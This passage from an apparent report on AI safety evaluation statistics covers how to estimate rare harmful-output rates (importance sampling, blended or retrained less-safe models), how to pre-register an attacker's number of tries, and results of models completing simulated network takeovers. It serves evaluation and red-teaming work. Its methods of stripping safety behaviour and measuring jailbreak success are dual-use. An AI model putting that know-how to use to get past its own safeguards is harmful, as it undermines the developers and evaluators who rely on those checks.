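An evaluator can run fewer trials if each one is more informative. Kaur points out that one run of a strong attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a success to get equally strong evidence that the success rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure both before relying on them.

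Another approach is to assume a pattern in the success rates and extrapolate from common successes to rare ones, as SABER and Jones and colleagues do. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes predicting how many tries a given prompt will take to produce its first unsafe response, then calibrating that prediction to get a reliable lower bound. Developers could use such a bound to limit how often a user may resend a prompt.

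Importance sampling estimates the rate more directly. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that produces the rare output much more often, then weights each output to correct for the change. The weight is the probability that the original model would write that exact output, divided by the probability that the altered one would. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model does so in 100 of 500 runs. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those answers, each counts as 1/2,000 of a success. The 100 answers add up to 0.05 successes in 500 runs, or 1 in 10,000.

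Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 313 harmful requests and five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With plain sampling, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, and 74% at least once when it gave 10,000. Angell and colleagues also built a less safe version of each model by altering its internal activity, and tuned it on a tenth of the requests. Using these versions for importance sampling, they matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

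This is good evidence for rates high enough to check with 10,000 samples, but not for much lower ones. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from their main comparison if none of the 10,000 plain samples contained a harmful answer. They also tested only one-turn requests, on models that don't reason before answering.

Their results also show that a precise estimate for one request may not hold when the request is reworded. When they had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten, in one case from under one in a million to 19%. Since an attacker can also reword a request, an evaluator may learn more by using the saved runs to test different wordings than by using them to refine a single estimate.

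A second method reportedly saves more trials. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's probabilities for each next token with those of a less safe version. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often and increasing the original model's share. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly along a straight line as that share rises, and they extend the line to the original model. If compliance fell from 30% to 3% to 0.3% as the original's share rose from 50% to 60% to 70%, the line would predict a rate of about three in a million for the original alone.

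They tested the method on one small open model, Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused in all 100 runs. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 runs. The new method sorted them as well as plain sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, though their version drew directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

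Ranking requests by success rate is easier than estimating each rate, but deciding whether a model is below a limit requires the rates themselves. A method could rank every request correctly and still estimate all the rates ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. For now the method looks more useful for choosing which requests to test thousands of times than for showing that a model is below a limit.

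Importance sampling doesn't rely on such a pattern, and its estimates are right on average, but a single test can still mislead. If the altered model almost never produces the kind of harmful answer that the original does, most tests will miss that answer and give a rate that is too low, while the rare test that includes it will give it an enormous weight. The original model's refusals don't reveal this problem, so a low estimate with a narrow margin of error may mean only that the evaluator altered the model in the wrong way. The altered model also has to produce the event. The non-profit ARC compared methods on very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024) and found that importance sampling did best, but noted that it fails when no one can find an example of the event.

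*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger reductions in computing for still rarer events. The method retrains the model's weights to make the event common. On the most easily verified events, which had probabilities below one in ten million, the paper reports that this reduced computing by an average factor of more than 800, even counting the retraining. The tests used two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs. That could be precise enough if the estimate is a thousand times below the highest acceptable rate, but not if it is only five times below.

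*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using 8 million generated texts to study outputs with an estimated probability of 1 in 100 trillion. Yang and colleagues object that no independent measurement confirms the paper's rarest estimates. In their own comparison, the method never found events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model rather than an altered one. They pause it partway through many responses, copy the unfinished ones that look most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. They then weight each remaining response to correct for the copying and dropping. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if they guess poorly which responses will turn harmful, although poor guesses make the method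 less efficient. An evaluator who later changes the definition of success can reuse the same samples.

All these sampling methods need more access than an ordinary customer has. The methods from Angell and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues need the model's weights, and the one from Liu and colleagues uses the model's internal activity to judge unfinished responses. Pernice and Aranguri's method needs the probability of every possible next token, plus a less safe version of the same model. A developer has all of this for its own models. An outside evaluator who can only send requests and read the replies would have to run the full number of trials or ask the developer for access.

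## Writing the attacker's tries into an analysis plan

The number of test trials needed depends on how many tries the attacker gets and how much risk the decision-maker will accept. An evaluator can set both in an analysis plan, which is written before the test and fixes what they will measure, how they will estimate it and which decision follows from each result. Developers' published thresholds and the official guidance cover only part of what the plan needs.

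### What current documents specify

In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says a model has "CB-1" chemical and biological weapons capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Neither definition includes a success rate, a number of tries or a risk limit.

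Anthropic instead makes an overall judgement from automated tests, trials with human participants, expert red-teaming and outside assessments. In September 2026 it said it held its view that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, partly because the model hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had contributed to the Mythos 5.1 verdict. A reader can't tell whether "some uncertainty" means a 5% chance of being wrong or a 40% chance. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can rerun a weapons programme 7,000 times, but evaluators could state k and R for the automated tests, which they can rerun.

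The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research, so a plan should state which version of the thresholds it uses.

OpenAI uses named levels too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's determination that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by the threshold they inform, so readers can at least see which results bear on which decision. OpenAI and Google have built repeated tries into some of their scoring, as with OpenAI's one success in 16 trials for GPT-5.2 and Google's 5 to 30 attempts per challenge. Those numbers describe the attacker as well as the test only if the threat model gives the attacker the same number of tries.

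One public tracker, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, states its number of tries by defining its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt". On the chemical test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7%, both under a 10% limit. With ten independent tries at one randomly chosen request, the chance of a break could be as high as 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% for Gemini 4 Neon.

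Official guidance covers the evaluator's trials more than the attacker's tries. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices released for comment in January 2026. According to Princeton University researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which concerns n. They report that the draft also notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour. That is a reason to use pass@k, but "worst case" is undefined until someone specifies the number of tries.

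The Princeton researchers want NIST to require repeated runs, and in their own work they run each task five times to check whether an agent behaves consistently for the people who rely on it. Five runs are far too few to assess the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, because five failures in a row can't rule out a per-attempt success rate of 45%.

The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the ten-member international network, leaves out tests of agents and refers evaluators elsewhere for those, including to NIST's draft.

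McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Its first version is a checklist of 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with it. The checklist doesn't cover cyberattacks. It also governs only disclosure, so a developer could disclose everything about a test and still have picked k after seeing the results.

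The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI under its AI Act. Anthropic documents how it meets the code in a separate compliance framework, so its commitments may appear there as well as in a system card.

### One result under each measure

These documents leave much to the reader, as a result from April 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

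The exact 95% interval for the per-attempt rate runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. The table converts the observed rate and both ends of that interval into risk over repeated tries, assuming that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Measure | Observed rate converted | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | 30% | 6.7% | 65.2% |
| At least one success in 3 tries | 65.7% | 18.7% | 95.8% |
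| At least one success in 10 tries | 97.2% | 50% | 99.997% |
| Success on all 3 tries | 2.7% | 0.03% | 27.8% |
| Success on all 10 tries | 0.0006% | effectively 0 | 1.4% |

If the limit R is 10%, the result is over it on pass@10 even at the lower end of the interval, and under it on pass^10 even at the upper end. The estimated per-attempt rate is three times the limit, but ten trials can't rule out a true rate below 10%. Someone who hadn't chosen a measure in advance could defend calling the result over the limit, under it, or inconclusive.

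The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the model. Pass@10 therefore describes an attacker whose failures go unnoticed. If half of all failures locked the attacker out, the observed per-attempt success rate would give only a 46% chance of success, even with unlimited tries.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The observed per-attempt rate doubled from 30% to 60%, but the chance of at least one success in ten tries rose only from 97.2% to 99.99%. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one is better. If both versions had the same success rate of about 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

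By December the choice of measure mattered less for two OpenAI models, because with their cyber safeguards switched off they solved a harder simulated network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

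Twelve successes in 12 trials put the true rate above 78% with 95% confidence, so an attacker with three tries has a 98.9% or higher chance of succeeding at least once. The same trials show much less about repeated success, because at a rate of 78% the chance of succeeding ten times in a row is about 8%.

### What the plan has to settle

Before the first trial, the plan has to state:

- who the attacker is, what access they start with and how much they can spend
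- the number of tries k, worked out from that budget and from any limit on time or access
- what counts as one try, including where the evaluator cuts it off
- what the attacker may change between tries
- how someone will confirm a recorded success
- the estimator and the confidence level
- the risk limit R, and whether it covers one attacker or all of them
- when testing stops, and which runs count
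- the range of k over which the evaluator will check the decision

The December test illustrates two of these. A setup error gave both OpenAI models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although neither had login credentials. The results therefore describe an attacker who already has a foothold, and Mathur reports that AISI will test starts from both outside and inside the network. An infrastructure fault also cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. The success rate is 100% if that run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. Excluding a run is reasonable when the fault has nothing to do with the model, but an evaluator who decides after the test can choose whichever result suits them.

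The definition of a try has to match how the attacker would spend their money. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the 100-million-token budget and expects further progress beyond it. An attacker may therefore do better with a few long runs than with many short ones. Suppose $10,000 buys either 250 runs with a 0.04% chance of success each or 25 longer runs with a 1% chance each. The short runs give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success and the long runs about 22%, so a plan that tests only the short runs would miss the better strategy.

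For attacks on a model's safeguards, the plan also has to define a try as either one message or a whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks, and a limit on one type can't simply carry over to the other.

### Choosing k after seeing the results

Suppose a developer sets R at 10% but does not specify k. It runs 1,000 trials and sees two successes, which puts the 95% upper bound on p at 0.63%. At that bound, pass@16 is 9.6% and pass@17 is 10.2%, so the model passes only if k is 16 or less.

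The developer might now set k to 10, arguing that it bans accounts quickly. A critic might reply that attackers can open new accounts and set k to 100, which gives an upper bound of 47%. Both arguments are reasonable, but each side already knew which verdict its choice of k would produce.

This will happen whenever the upper bound on p, written u, is above zero and below R. The largest k that passes is the whole number at or just below:

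- ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − u)

Anyone who knows u can calculate this and then look for a threat model under which the model passes. The 95% confidence level also loses its meaning if a developer lowers k until the model passes, because it describes how often a rule fixed in advance would wrongly pass a model.

An evaluator may have good reasons to change k after a test. The price of a run may fall, or a new attack may let people skip the account checks that had limited their tries. The evaluator should then publish the verdicts under the original and new k side by side and explain the change. Readers can then judge whether the explanation would have seemed as convincing if the result had gone the other way.

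### A plan for an attacker with $10,000

A hypothetical plan shows how the entries fit together. A developer wants to know whether its new model would let a small criminal group take over an unmonitored company network.

| What the plan settles | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One group with $10,000, a connection to the network and no passwords |
| Number of tries | 250, at $40 a run |
| One try | A run on a clean copy of the network, until the model finishes or reaches a fixed token limit |
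| Changes between tries | None except random variation in the model's output |
| Confirmation | The model retrieves a marked file, and a reviewer checks the saved record for shortcuts |
| Estimator | Exact 95% upper bound on p, converted to pass@250 |
| Risk limit | 10% for one group |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first confirmed success or after 7,109 failures, and replace runs that crash for outside reasons |
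| Range of k | 125 to 500 |

To keep pass@250 at or below 10%, p can be at most 0.042%, or about 1 in 2,370. The formula for a test with no successes then gives 7,109 trials, which would cost $284,360 at $40 each.

The price of a run hardly affects that total. If runs cost $4, the attacker would have 2,500 tries and the evaluator would need ten times as many trials, at a tenth of the price. With R at 10% and 95% confidence, a test without successes costs about 28 times the attacker's budget whatever a run costs. (At a limit of 5%, it is about 58 times.)

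The exception is an attacker whose tightest limit is something other than money. If each run took a day and the group could manage only one at a time for a month, k would be 30. The evaluator would then need 853 trials, which would cost $34,120. Establishing such a limit can therefore save the evaluator far more than a discount on computing would.

The stopping rule also makes dangerous models cheap to identify, because the test reaches its full cost only if no trial succeeds. If p is 1%, the first success comes after about 100 trials on average, which cost $4,000. If p is exactly at the limit, the test costs about $90,000 on average.

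A developer whose model fails the test because of one successful attack will be tempted to keep testing. A test planned from the start to allow one success would need about 11,260 trials. Suppose the developer instead plans 7,109 trials with no successes allowed, then extends the test to 11,260 trials after seeing a single success. A model whose attack success rate is exactly at the limit would get two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The developer can correct for this with a slightly stricter rule if the plan includes the extension from the beginning.

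The last entry guards against an error in k. After 7,109 failures, the upper bound on the group's chance of success depends on its budget:

| Attacker's budget | Tries (k) | Upper bound on pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 125 | 5.1% |
| $10,000 | 250 | 10% |
| $20,000 | 500 | 19% |
| $100,000 | 2,500 | 65% |

The model only just passes if the group has $10,000, so the result can't support a release if the group might have $20,000 or if the price per run halves. Covering the whole planned range would take 14,217 trials and cost $568,680. The developer should state in the plan, in advance, whether the decision will be based on the middle of the range or the top. If it will be based on the middle, the developer should also commit to reviewing the decision when prices fall.

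### When the full test costs too much

Suppose the evaluator has only $40,000, enough for 1,000 trials. If none succeeds, the upper bound on pass@250 is 53%, far above the 10% limit, so the result can't show that the model meets the limit. But the same trials are good at finding a serious problem. A model with a 0.5% success rate would succeed at least once in 99.3% of such tests, and one success is enough to settle the question.

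The evaluator could lower the confidence level, but this saves less than one might expect:

| Confidence | Trials without success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,109 | $284,360 |
| 90% | 5,464 | $218,560 |
| 80% | 3,819 | $152,760 |
| 50% | 1,645 | $65,800 |
| 34% | 1,000 | $40,000 |

At 34% confidence, a model exactly at the limit would pass about two times in three. A decision-maker might accept 80% or 90% confidence for a moderate harm that the developer could reverse by withdrawing the model. For anything worse, the test in the table's feasible row would be little better than no test.

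Angell and colleagues measured a 10- to 20-fold saving in trials from extrapolation, but only on single requests. If it carried over to long agent runs, 7,109 trials would shrink to between about 360 and 710, at a cost of roughly $14,000 to $28,000. It may not carry over, because the altered model's probabilities differ slightly from the original's at each of many thousands of tokens in a long run. Those differences multiply, so a few runs could dominate the estimate. Methods that fit a curve to observed success rates have a more basic problem, since a test without successes gives them almost nothing to fit.

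*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes another way to extrapolate, a Bayesian method that combines the trials with a prior (what the evaluator believed beforehand) and gives a range for the underlying success rate. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the invented plan would need 7,108 trials, one fewer than before. If the evaluator also counted 3,000 failures by last year's model as the new model's, the plan would need only 4,108 trials, costing $164,320. But that assumes the new model is no better at the attack than the old one, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

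Testing the stages of an attack separately can save many more trials. If an attack had four stages and success at each were independent of the others, showing that each stage succeeds less than 14.3% of the time would be enough, because the whole attack would then succeed less than about 0.042% of the time (0.143^4). That takes 20 trials of each stage, 80 in all, with no successes. This calculation requires independence, but a run that goes well at one stage may be more likely to go well at the next, as was probably true of participants in the biology trial.

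A safer argument uses only the hardest stage. The whole attack can't succeed more often than that stage does when the evaluator starts the model from the best position an attacker could reach. If a run at the stage costs $5, then 7,109 failures cost $35,545, which the evaluator can afford. But 7,109 failures are enough only if the attacker can't save their progress. If they can return to the hardest stage for $5 each time, they have 2,000 tries at it, and the test again costs about $284,000.

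Component tests are also useful as a warning. In AISI's April results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished the attack. Counting only completed attacks would have given it the same score, zero, as a model that got stuck at the first step. High component scores don't establish that a model can carry out the full attack, though. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test separate skills, but finished the full attack in 30% of attempts.

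The remaining option is to treat the capability as not ruled out and add safeguards accordingly. Anthropic already does this for CB-1. In the Opus 5 card, it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold, and it applies the matching protections anyway. It adds that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once those protections are in place.

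This inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless requests. The developer also has to test the safeguards, and an attacker can retry against those too. But the developer can limit those tries by closing accounts or restricting access, unless someone is running a copy of the model on their own hardware.

The best use of the invented plan's $40,000 is probably to combine these options. The evaluator would first test the hardest stage, provided that attackers can't save their progress, and would stop if the model succeeded even once at the whole attack. The developer would treat the capability as present unless all 7,109 trials of that stage failed. The plan has to include that default from the start, because a developer that has already paid for 1,000 failures will find it hard to accept that they don't justify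 a release.
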